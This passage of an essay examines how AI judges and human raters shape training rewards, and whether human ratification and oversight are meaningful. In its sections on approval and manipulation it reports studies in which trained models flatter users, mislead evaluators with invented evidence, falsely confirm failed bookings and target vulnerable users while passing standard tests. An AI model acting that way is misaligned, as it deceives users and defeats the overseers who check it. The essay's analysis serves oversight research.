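- **Quotations, reasoning and verdicts.** Raters reached 86% when the judge was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.
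- **Two opposing arguments from the AI.** Accuracy was 64.9%, not reliably different from no help. Raters may have ignored the long text.

With enough raters to take a majority, the quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, or about 20% more signal than the judge alone. Some of those raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the judge's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A bonus for accuracy, worth an hour's pay, did not significantly change overall accuracy on the difficult sentences.

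The gains may also be hard to repeat. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to inflate it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, set its thresholds on separate data. It covered general knowledge, factual questions, long documents and detecting deception, with GPT-5-mini as the AI. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain from chance.

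People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect system for choosing between their answers would have scored about 78%. But those questions were hard to identify, because on the deception tasks the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues used untrained members of the public and a single, fairly small AI model, and experts might have added more.

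### What carries over to questions of taste

Both experiments had known correct answers. For the grieving user, the developer would need to use a panel's verdicts instead, and collect enough of them to learn when the judge's confidence is reliable. A judge that prefers advice to comfort in all 50 runs is consistent, but the public may still be evenly split.

The finding about assistance applies only partly here. Search results would help a rater check whether the bereavement group in reply B exists, but not whether this woman wants comfort or a plan. For that, the nearest equivalent may be to show the rater more of the conversation without the judge's verdict. A rater who sees the verdict may simply follow it, which is a danger for anyone who has to approve an AI's work.

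The effect of practice on raters is also harder to interpret. A fact-checker who comes to agree more with the experts has improved, but someone who rates condolences for a month may come to follow the guidelines more closely and judge less like the bereaved people she was supposed to resemble.

The idea of sending people only some of the questions carries over best, but a developer that wants legitimacy should not let the judge's confidence alone decide which ones. A judge that confidently chose D every time would never send the question of assisted dying to anyone. The developer could instead route by subject, sending every politically contested pair to the panel and leaving most questions of tone to the judge. If contested pairs are 5% of the total and people settle all of them at 65% accuracy, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79.25%, and the training signal falls to about 95% of its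 earlier level. A veto over every pair would lose the same amount of signal, but it would require twenty times as many human verdicts and the panel's choices would not reach the reward model.

### The labour bill

Human verdicts also cost money. Published accounts seldom give enough detail to work out a price per label, but hours are easier to estimate. The unaided raters in the fact-checking experiment gave about 25 verdicts per paid hour. The rate was about 14 in the later groups, which saw only sentences the judge was less sure about and mostly had AI output to read as well.

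If a rater gives 25 verdicts an hour at an assumed wage of $15 an hour, each verdict costs 60 cents, before agency fees or the cost of checking. One verdict on each of 10,000 pairs then takes about 400 hours and costs $6,000. Judging only a random fifth of the pairs takes 80 hours and costs $1,200, while having a panel of seven judge every pair takes 2,800 hours and costs $42,000. One new verdict on each of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF would cost about $190,000. Verdicts would cost more if raters had to read long replies carefully.

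A developer should first measure how accurate its judge and raters are on the task. The test that Calderon and colleagues propose needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 examples. With three annotators, that is 150 to 300 verdicts, or one to two person-days of work. This may be enough to decide whether a judge can replace an annotator, but not to estimate how much a veto would change the training signal. If a judge matches the standard on 80 of 100 pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 72% and 88%. A discarding veto would add about 25% to the signal if accuracy is 72%, but remove about 21% if it is 88%. With 1,000 pairs, the range narrows to between about 77.5% and 82.5%.

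## Is approval still valid when a model has been trained to win it?

Random mistakes by raters mostly mean that the developer needs more data, but mistakes that a model can learn to provoke are more serious. Suppose the grieving user's chatbot drafts a third reply, reply E, which praises her remarkable strength and confidently recommends a bereavement group that does not exist. Raters like the warmth and don't ring the number, so reply E wins its comparisons and training makes similar replies more common. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever wins approval, including flattery and well-hidden errors.

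### From a slight preference to a habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this process mathematically. Sycophancy usually means telling users what they want to hear, and the paper studies the case where a model endorses a user's false belief. In its idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the reply's reward, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards and away from the original model.

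Suppose 20% of the original model's replies are flattering, and 60 of 100 raters prefer a flattering reply to one that is otherwise as good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, flattery is then worth about 0.41 points of reward. The share of flattering replies rises to 27% at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. A modest majority of raters can therefore produce a model that flatters in nearly every reply, which even the 60 might not have wanted.

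The same pressure reduces sycophancy where raters prefer corrections. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement increased on those questions and fell on the others.

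They also conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because she is likely to believe any mistakes the prompt contains. If they are right, the user may be the easiest person to win over, even though she has the best claim to judge a reply addressed to her.

### More convincing, no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

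| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. For the general chatbot preferences, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a drop of 1.8 points. After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more plausible invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's attempt passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize as wrong.

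The models were small and the time limits were tight. Wen and colleagues also used a stand-in for human approval as the programming reward, which they designed after watching how evaluators checked programs. But when they rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was the cause.

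Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could see that approval no longer matched correctness. A developer training a chatbot to comfort people would usually see only that approval had gone up, and could easily take that for improvement.

### When users supply the ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users could not see that it had. The chatbot learned to confirm bookings that had not gone through. In another, users talked about problems such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage the users who rewarded encouragement.

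The harm was also selective. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. The experiment shows that a high average rating can conceal serious harm to a few people, but it cannot establish how often this happens, because real users may not behave like simulated ones.

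A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not report how much the user ratings contributed.

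User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it because a small group of users who tried it liked it. The user trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the test before release partly repeated the signal used in training. OpenAI called the release a mistake and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trial results are good.

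### Are raters really to blame?

The newest large study finds a weaker preference for agreement than this history suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public sets of human comparisons. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. Often the user was right or was describing a real experience, so agreeing was appropriate.

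When users made moral or interpersonal claims that an AI grader classed as invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How a developer recruits and instructs raters therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the two datasets also contain different conversations.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) looks at an earlier stage of training, in which models imitate example answers. In the three families of open models it examines, that stage supplied substantially more sycophantic examples than preference training did. This is good evidence against blaming raters for all of the sycophancy. But counting examples does not measure each stage's effect on the model, and Shapira and colleagues' result explains how a small bias in the reward can grow during training even if the model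 learned to flatter elsewhere.

### How far can approval be moved?

A model could also change people's opinions, not only cater to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this effect in experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, without knowing which, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics and had time to prepare, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

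In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, and none of the conversations was about approving a reward or a model. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. Still, a panel that discussed a proposal with a persuasive AI and voted the same afternoon would be voting near the effect's peak.

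### Argument or manipulation?

Changing someone's opinion a great deal is not wrong in itself, since a good argument can do it. One reasonable way to distinguish argument from manipulation is that an argument gives relevant reasons the listener can check, and loses force if they turn out to be bad, while manipulation would fail if the listener understood how it worked. Suppose a model tells a panel on assisted dying how legalisation has worked elsewhere. If the figures are accurate and the panel can question them, this is argument, however many votes it changes. The model would be manipulating the panel if it had learned which panellists fear dying in pain and described such a death only to them, even if every detail were true.

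The persuasion in the experiments is harder to classify, because it looked like argument but people couldn't reject the bad parts. It consisted largely of factual claims, with an unrestricted AI making about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

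Tailoring a message to someone's weaknesses is a clearer sign of manipulation, but the evidence that it works is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive and another that found personalisation had only small effects.

Approval figures cannot show whether a model won a vote with good reasons or by misleading the panel, because the reward is the same either way. A developer could get some evidence by correcting any false claims, letting the panel hear the strongest opposing case, and asking again some weeks later. Approval that survived this would be more likely to rest on reasons the panel accepts.

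### What manipulation does to consent

Stone and Mittelstadt require consent to be informed and voluntary. A buyer who was lied to about a car's mileage has still agreed to the sale, but she can usually cancel the contract once she finds out. Approval that a model wins by deception is defective in the same way. The people who gave it may stand by it after learning the truth, but the developer cannot make that choice for them.

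Even when a panel has the authority to set the standard, a model can win its approval in a way that makes the approval invalid. If one side wins a jury trial with forged evidence, a court can order a new trial even though the jurors voted sincerely, because their authority depends on reaching a verdict by their own judgement. Coyne objected to hiring only raters who agree with the designers because it destroys this independence, and training a model until the raters agree with it can have much the same effect.

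The same reply can therefore damage both accuracy and legitimacy. Reply E sends the grieving user to a group that doesn't exist, and the raters approved it because they believed the group was real. They also liked its warmth, but they could see for themselves that it was warm. If they simply prefer warm replies, the developer learns something true about their taste from that part of their approval.

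### Keeping approval out of the reward

A developer could respond by training on something else and letting people only accept or reject the result. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the search for a French speaker to explain why this should help. Asking people without warning to translate a French phrase will find someone who speaks the language. If the searcher advertises a million pounds for the translation, the first person to walk past can look the phrase up and win without speaking French. Similarly, a developer learns more from a test when the model was not trained to pass it.

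In the post's opening scenario, 90% of the developer's training ideas produce a bad model. If a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones, half the models that pass are good, up from 10% before the test. The gain is much smaller when good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are good, and good models are only twice as likely as bad ones to pass, about 2% of those that pass are good.

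Leaving the reviewers' verdicts out of the reward may not keep their test independent. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with what a developer wants to test. Approval is a clear example. Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs against two simple tests, and its programs then passed new tests that evaluators wrote themselves. If a reward comes from people who overlook the same things as the reviewers, it can teach a model to get past reviewers who took no part in its training. The veto offers better protection if the reviewers have more time, different expertise or information that the raters lacked.

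### Try again until they say yes

Even a well-separated veto weakens if the developer can keep retraining a rejected model and submitting it again. Suppose every version has a serious flaw, and the panel has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. The chance that at least one version is approved in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five attempts and 65% for ten. To keep the risk over ten attempts to 10%, the panel's error rate would have to be about 1% per attempt.

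This calculation assumes that the developer has no good model to submit. If each attempt were a fresh draw from the same mixture of good and bad models, repeated attempts would make at least one approval more likely, but would not raise the proportion of bad models among those the panel approved. The danger is greatest when the developer can't fix the flaw, or can hide it more easily than fix it.

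Retraining can also make each attempt more misleading than the last. If the panel explains each rejection and the developer fixes only what the panel noticed, the remaining flaws are the ones the panel tends to miss. The developer is then optimising the model against the panel's verdict, which makes the verdict a reward again, though a slow one. Suppose the chance of wrongful approval starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points with each attempt. A flawed model then has a 68% chance of being approved within five attempts, compared with 41% if the chance stays at 10%.

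The developer can't withhold the panel's reasons, because it needs them to make honest repairs. It could instead agree in advance to a limited number of attempts, tell each panel about earlier rejections, and have someone outside the company check that it repaired the original fault. If the same panel reviewed every attempt, its mistakes would probably not be independent, because it might remember an old flaw and look for it, or miss the same flaw each time.

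### AI judges can be fooled too

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI supervision, which would not inherit raters' biases directly. But a model can also learn to exploit an AI judge. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training, harmful behaviour often decreased. In the booking experiment, though, the chatbot stopped inventing bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which the judge was worse at catching.

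The wording of an AI judge's instructions can also make it favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each guide, the researchers trained one small model with it and another with an opposite guide. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to promote the value agreed inappropriately more often, at an average rate of 39.9% compared with 36.9%. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

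Paid human raters have one advantage over a single AI judge. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. An AI judge that scores every comparison has the same weaknesses every time, which makes them easier for a model to find, but also easier for the developer to find and correct.

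Taking people out of the reward therefore improves accuracy only if the AI judge is harder to exploit on that task, which a developer would have to test after training a model against it. It does remove the risk that training will manipulate raters into approving something, because the AI judge's approval doesn't count as anyone's consent. The developer would still need consent, or some other authorisation, from people who had a fair chance to discover what the judge missed.

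## Can human ratification avoid becoming a rubber stamp?

An approval step is a rubber stamp if its result would be the same whatever the reviewer was shown. Laziness and pressure from above are familiar causes, but a careful, honest reviewer with plenty of time can also end up approving everything because she wants to be right.

Suppose again that an AI judge is right on 80% of pairs and a reviewer on 65%, that their errors are independent, and that each reply is equally likely beforehand to be the better one. The judge picks reply B, but the reviewer reads both and thinks A is better. The judge is right and she is wrong on 28% of all pairs (0.80 × 0.35), while she is right and the judge is wrong on 13% (0.20 × 0.65). So when they disagree, the judge is right 68% of the time (0.28 ÷ 0.41). Her own reading should lower her confidence in the judge's pick from 80% to 68%, but B is still more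 likely to be the better reply. If accuracy is all she wants, she should approve every pick the judge makes, and the developer would get the same approvals if she never read the replies.

Her 65% is an average, though, and on some pairs she knows more. If she calls the bereavement group in reply B and finds that it doesn't exist, she may be 99% reliable on that pair, and the chance that the judge is right drops to about 4%. She should trust herself on any pair where she is more reliable than the judge.

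She may also care about some mistakes more than others, because blocking a sound verdict may only waste a pair, while approving a bad one may teach the model something harmful. When she disagrees with the judge, blocking makes sense if a wrong approval would be more than about 2.2 times as harmful as a wrong block (0.28 ÷ 0.13). With a judge that is right on 95% of pairs, a wrong approval would have to be about ten times as harmful.

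### Asking for a decision instead of a prediction

When a developer asks a panel member whether she accepts a proposal, it is not asking her to predict anything, so the calculation does not apply to her. Suppose the judge favours reply D, which supports legalising assisted dying. She may be certain that most people prefer D and still vote against it, because she doesn't want a chatbot taking sides on legislation. Similarly, someone who votes for a candidate twenty points behind in the polls hasn't made a mistake. The judge's 80% is how often it matches a stated standard, and she is not trying to match that standard when she votes.

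It is safer to ask each panel member "Do you accept this?" than the more natural "Do we accept this?" A member could take the second question to mean "Will most of us accept this?" and try to forecast the group's view. The judge probably forecasts that view better than she does, so she would again have a reason to defer to it. If members answer only for themselves, the counting rule can turn their answers into a collective decision.

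The instructions should also separate questions of fact from the question of acceptance. A member can sensibly defer to a reliable checker on how many people have used an assisted-dying law abroad and still decide for herself whether the chatbot should draw a conclusion from that number. She can also choose to leave questions of tone to the judge. The developer shouldn't score members on how often they match the judge or the majority, since that turns the task back into prediction. It should also tell members what will happen if they refuse, because otherwise refusing may feel like failing the task.

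Better wording may not be enough. In the main experiments on how people respond to a machine's suggestions, participants did prediction or labelling tasks, so the results do not show whether people resist suggestions any better when asked for a decision.

### Why reviewers miss faults

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. Unlike the deference in the calculation, it leads a reviewer to approve even when evidence she can see should have changed her mind. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people make predictions with a recommendation from either an algorithm or another participant. Some could adjust the recommendation, and others had to accept it. People chose the algorithm more often when they could adjust its output, but they were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate,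 and the final decisions were less accurate. Jain and colleagues found something similar in fact-checking, where raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

A good judge also makes faults rare, and people tend to miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) notes that only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

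Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets in visual search. Searchers may become readier to answer that nothing is there, or may press the usual button before they have finished looking. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) argues that they disengage from the task. If reading a chatbot's replies resembles visual search, a reviewer with 10,000 verdicts, 100 of them seriously faulty, would miss about 30 of the faulty ones, compared with 7 in every 100 if faults were common. Reading is not visual search, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But the danger is plausible, and it grows as the judge improves and faults become rarer.

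A suggestion can pull people's answers towards it, an effect called anchoring, even on questions of taste where there may be no error to miss. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. In the main experiment, groups of five people read excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination and chose the themes that applied, such as mistrust or pressure from family. Some worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list labelled as AI-generated, or highlighted options on the screen.

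Of the themes that GPT-4 suggested, 40% had majority support among annotators who worked unaided, compared with 81–87% among those who saw the suggestions. All five annotators chose a suggested theme 8% of the time without help and 28–38% of the time with it, and highlighting had the strongest effect. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the shift. Annotators who saw suggestions worked no faster, but most felt more confident.

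Once annotators had seen GPT-4's suggested labels, their approval was no longer an independent check on the model. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the majority of unaided annotators, the average was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. Against the majority of annotators who had seen the suggestions, the same labels averaged 0.79. Annotators also applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 19 of 200 excerpts when they saw suggestions, up from 4 without them. Their labels were not necessarily worse, since the suggestions may have pointed out themes that unaided readers overlooked, and annotators did about as well on simple comprehension checks in every condition.

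A developer could easily make the same mistake in the grieving user's case. If it shows raters the judge's choice between comfort and advice and then reports that they agree with the judge 85% of the time, that figure partly measures their willingness to defer to the judge. Seeing the choice would also make the raters agree with each other more, so high agreement among them wouldn't reveal the problem.

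### Rules that count on people to catch errors

Many governments respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. He concludes that the policies create a false sense of security, which helps agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility when an algorithm does harm.

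*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary diagnostic tool called DocBot. Hospitals consider such tools because they may outperform doctors, then count on the doctors to notice when the tools are wrong. DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. If their errors are independent and each case has two equally likely answers, DocBot is right in 69% of the cases where a doctor disagrees with it. The article also cites research in which human involvement tended to reduce accuracy on tasks where the AI outperformed people.

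However, some evidence suggests that people can catch some errors, especially when they have information that the software lacks. Green acknowledges a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of workers who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline. When a technical fault gave them wrong risk scores for some families, they were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) reports preliminary results from a controlled experiment suggesting that human oversight of algorithmic management can improve decisions and increase workers' trust. These findings are a reason to test each group of reviewers on its specific task before relying on it, which Green also wants.

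His first criticism applies less to a panel with authority. If the panel rejects reply D because it doesn't want the chatbot taking sides, it hardly matters that the panel is bad at detecting errors. But his criticism about false security still applies fully, because a developer can use a panel's approval to present its own choice as the public's.

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification democratically before the agency could go ahead. This is a sound order for a developer to follow too. But the public's approval is itself a ratification, and it could become as empty as the ones Green criticises if the public hears only the agency's side.

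### Does a powerless human still reassure people?

People care a lot about who makes a decision. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each, with the systems' features varied at random. Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the decision rather than the AI alone. Cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10% had about the same effect. A right to human review after a rejection added 16 points, and an independent bias audit added 7.

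Applicants did not value human review more when the system made more mistakes, which suggests that they wanted it for more than correcting mistakes. Wang and colleagues think applicants may partly value procedure for its own sake, though they allow that people may have doubted that appeals would work in a system full of errors. The choices were also hypothetical, and the features cost nothing.

The humans in that experiment had the final decision. The evidence on humans with no real influence is mixed. Wang and colleagues mention a study of loan decisions in which adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair people thought the process was. They also cite older experiments in which a chance to speak made a decision seem fairer even when it came too late to change anything. In another experiment they cite, people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust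 it, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecast much. According to In-Mind, a purely symbolic human role can make an AI system feel more familiar, and patients may trust DocBot more after a doctor has approved its diagnosis, even if her approval made it no more accurate.

Who makes the decision may also matter. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that, of the characteristics tested, only the decision-maker's profile affected how able, benevolent and honest people thought the decision-maker was. *Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a Dutch student thesis with 164 participants, provides weak evidence in the same direction. It found that people saw algorithmic decisions by local government as less legitimate without human oversight.

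These findings all concern perceived legitimacy. If people trust a process more because a human is involved, without knowing whether that person can change anything, a developer can earn their trust with a reviewer who has no power. Public approval of "human oversight" is therefore poor evidence that the oversight works.

### What the law counts as human involvement

European law has had to distinguish real human involvement from the appearance of it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

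An organization could get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. The European data protection authorities therefore say, in guidelines that Green discusses, that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment, *Case C‑634/21* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA said that it only provided information and that its partners made the decisions. The Court disagreed. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* explains that a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant, apply or end a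 contract. The Court was worried that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step. It noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*).

By the same reasoning, a panel's approval of an AI judge's proposals would count for little if the panel nearly always followed them. Such frequent agreement is a sensible trigger for legal protection, but it does not show whether a bank clerk defers to the score or examines each application and usually agrees with it.

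Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (INNOQ, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's recommendations, and stop the system (activeMind.legal). It is much harder to verify that an overseer stayed aware of her own bias than to verify that the system has a stop button.

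These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

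None of this law governs training labels. Article 22 protects people from decisions about them, and Article 14 covers certain systems in use. A judgment that reply A is better than reply B is neither a decision about a person nor a system in use, so a developer would be adopting these tests voluntarily. They are worth adopting because they check whether the reviewer has the power, competence and information to reach a different result.

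### An AI drafts the award and a person signs it

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private dispute resolution, offers a working example of ratification. Its AI arbitrator, trained on more than 1,500 past AAA awards, handles construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. According to Dominic Sinnott of the law firm Gowling WLG, it is available only for cases begun after 3 November 2025, and only if both parties opt in. The parties first correct the AI's summaries of their submissions and comment on its analysis. A human arbitrator then reviews the analysis and comments, and issues the award.

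AAA (2025) stated in an information sheet that only a human arbitrator can finalise an award, and that the arbitrators who check the system's work are trained to oversee it. When it launched the service, AAA said these arbitrators can also revise the AI's draft. As described, this meets most of the legal tests. The parties have also agreed to the method, unlike chatbot users, and they can correct mistakes about their case before anyone decides it.

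The results so far provide little evidence of whether the human review has any effect. AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, together with "100% Human Judgment". Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes the savings as expectations, which the AAA has yet to show it can sustain. The AAA does not appear to have published how often arbitrators change a draft, or how often they would have reached a different result without one. An arbitrator who starts from a well-written draft is in much the same position as Schroeder's annotators. Her greater expertise and her concern for her reputation may help her resist the draft's influence, but this needs testing.

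### Getting reviewers to look

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have reviewers judge before they see the AI's verdict. A rater would choose between comfort and advice for the grieving user and record her choice before learning what the judge chose. For a set of principles, panel members could write down what they wanted before reading the draft. This takes more effort than checking a finished proposal, and it doesn't stop a reviewer from deferring to the AI afterwards, but comparing her first and final answers can show whether she did. In the running illustration, the reviewer and the judge should disagree on 41% of pairs. If her first answers differ from the judge's at that rate and her final ones differ on only 3%, the developer knows that she is deferring.

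A developer can also plant verdicts that it knows to be faulty and count how many the reviewers block. This measures vigilance and also makes faults less rare. In a batch of 10,000 verdicts with 100 real faults, adding 1,000 planted ones would raise the share of faults from 1% to 10%. Reaching 50%, the rate at which Wolfe's searchers missed so few targets, would take 9,800 planted verdicts and nearly double the reading.

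The evidence that planted cases help people find real targets is not strong. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that they did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), which examines the same remedy, notes that the low-prevalence effect has resisted most attempts to reduce it. Planted cases are still useful for measuring how many faults a reviewer catches, but a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could plausibly be missing up to 14% of such faults.

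*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that rewards, motivation and false feedback can also help searchers. A developer could reasonably pay a quality checker for each real fault she finds, but it should not pay a panel member for voting a particular way. Giving a panel false feedback about its performance would undermine the informed judgement that its authority depends on.

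Planted faults work only where everyone agrees what a fault is, such as a referral to a bereavement group that doesn't exist. For questions of taste, the developer could instead use a test that needs no right answer. It would split a panel at random, then tell one half that the AI judge recommends putting comfort before advice and the other half that it recommends the reverse. If 80% of each half approve the recommendation they were given, the panel is paying little attention to its content. Because the test misleads at least half the panel, the members should agree in advance to some test of this kind, learn the truth afterwards and vote again.

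None of these measures will work if reviewers have too much to read. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) reports that Green told the *Financial Times* that people who oversee algorithms face this problem, with many cases and a tight schedule. Quick verdicts on 10,000 pairs would take 400 hours, and reviewers could instead use that time to spend ten minutes on each of 2,400 pairs. The smaller sample is probably the better use of the money if faults take effort to find, and shorter sessions should help if minds wander. Extra time alone will not prevent anchoring, though. Schroeder's annotators spent 66–79 seconds on each excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 seconds without them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions, but they still followed them.

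### Making a refusal count

An organisation that requires a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the AI makes it easier to approve than to object, so it should require reasons for both. A good reason for approval cites a detail of the case. For example, a reviewer might approve a suggestion to bring a friend because the user said she couldn't face the flat alone. An auditor can then check whether the reason fits the case. Reviewers may still copy the AI's explanation or invent a reason after deciding, so they should write their reason before they see the explanation. Requiring reasons suits paid reviewers and officials better than panels with authority, because the developer could put pressure on panel members who had to explain their votes.

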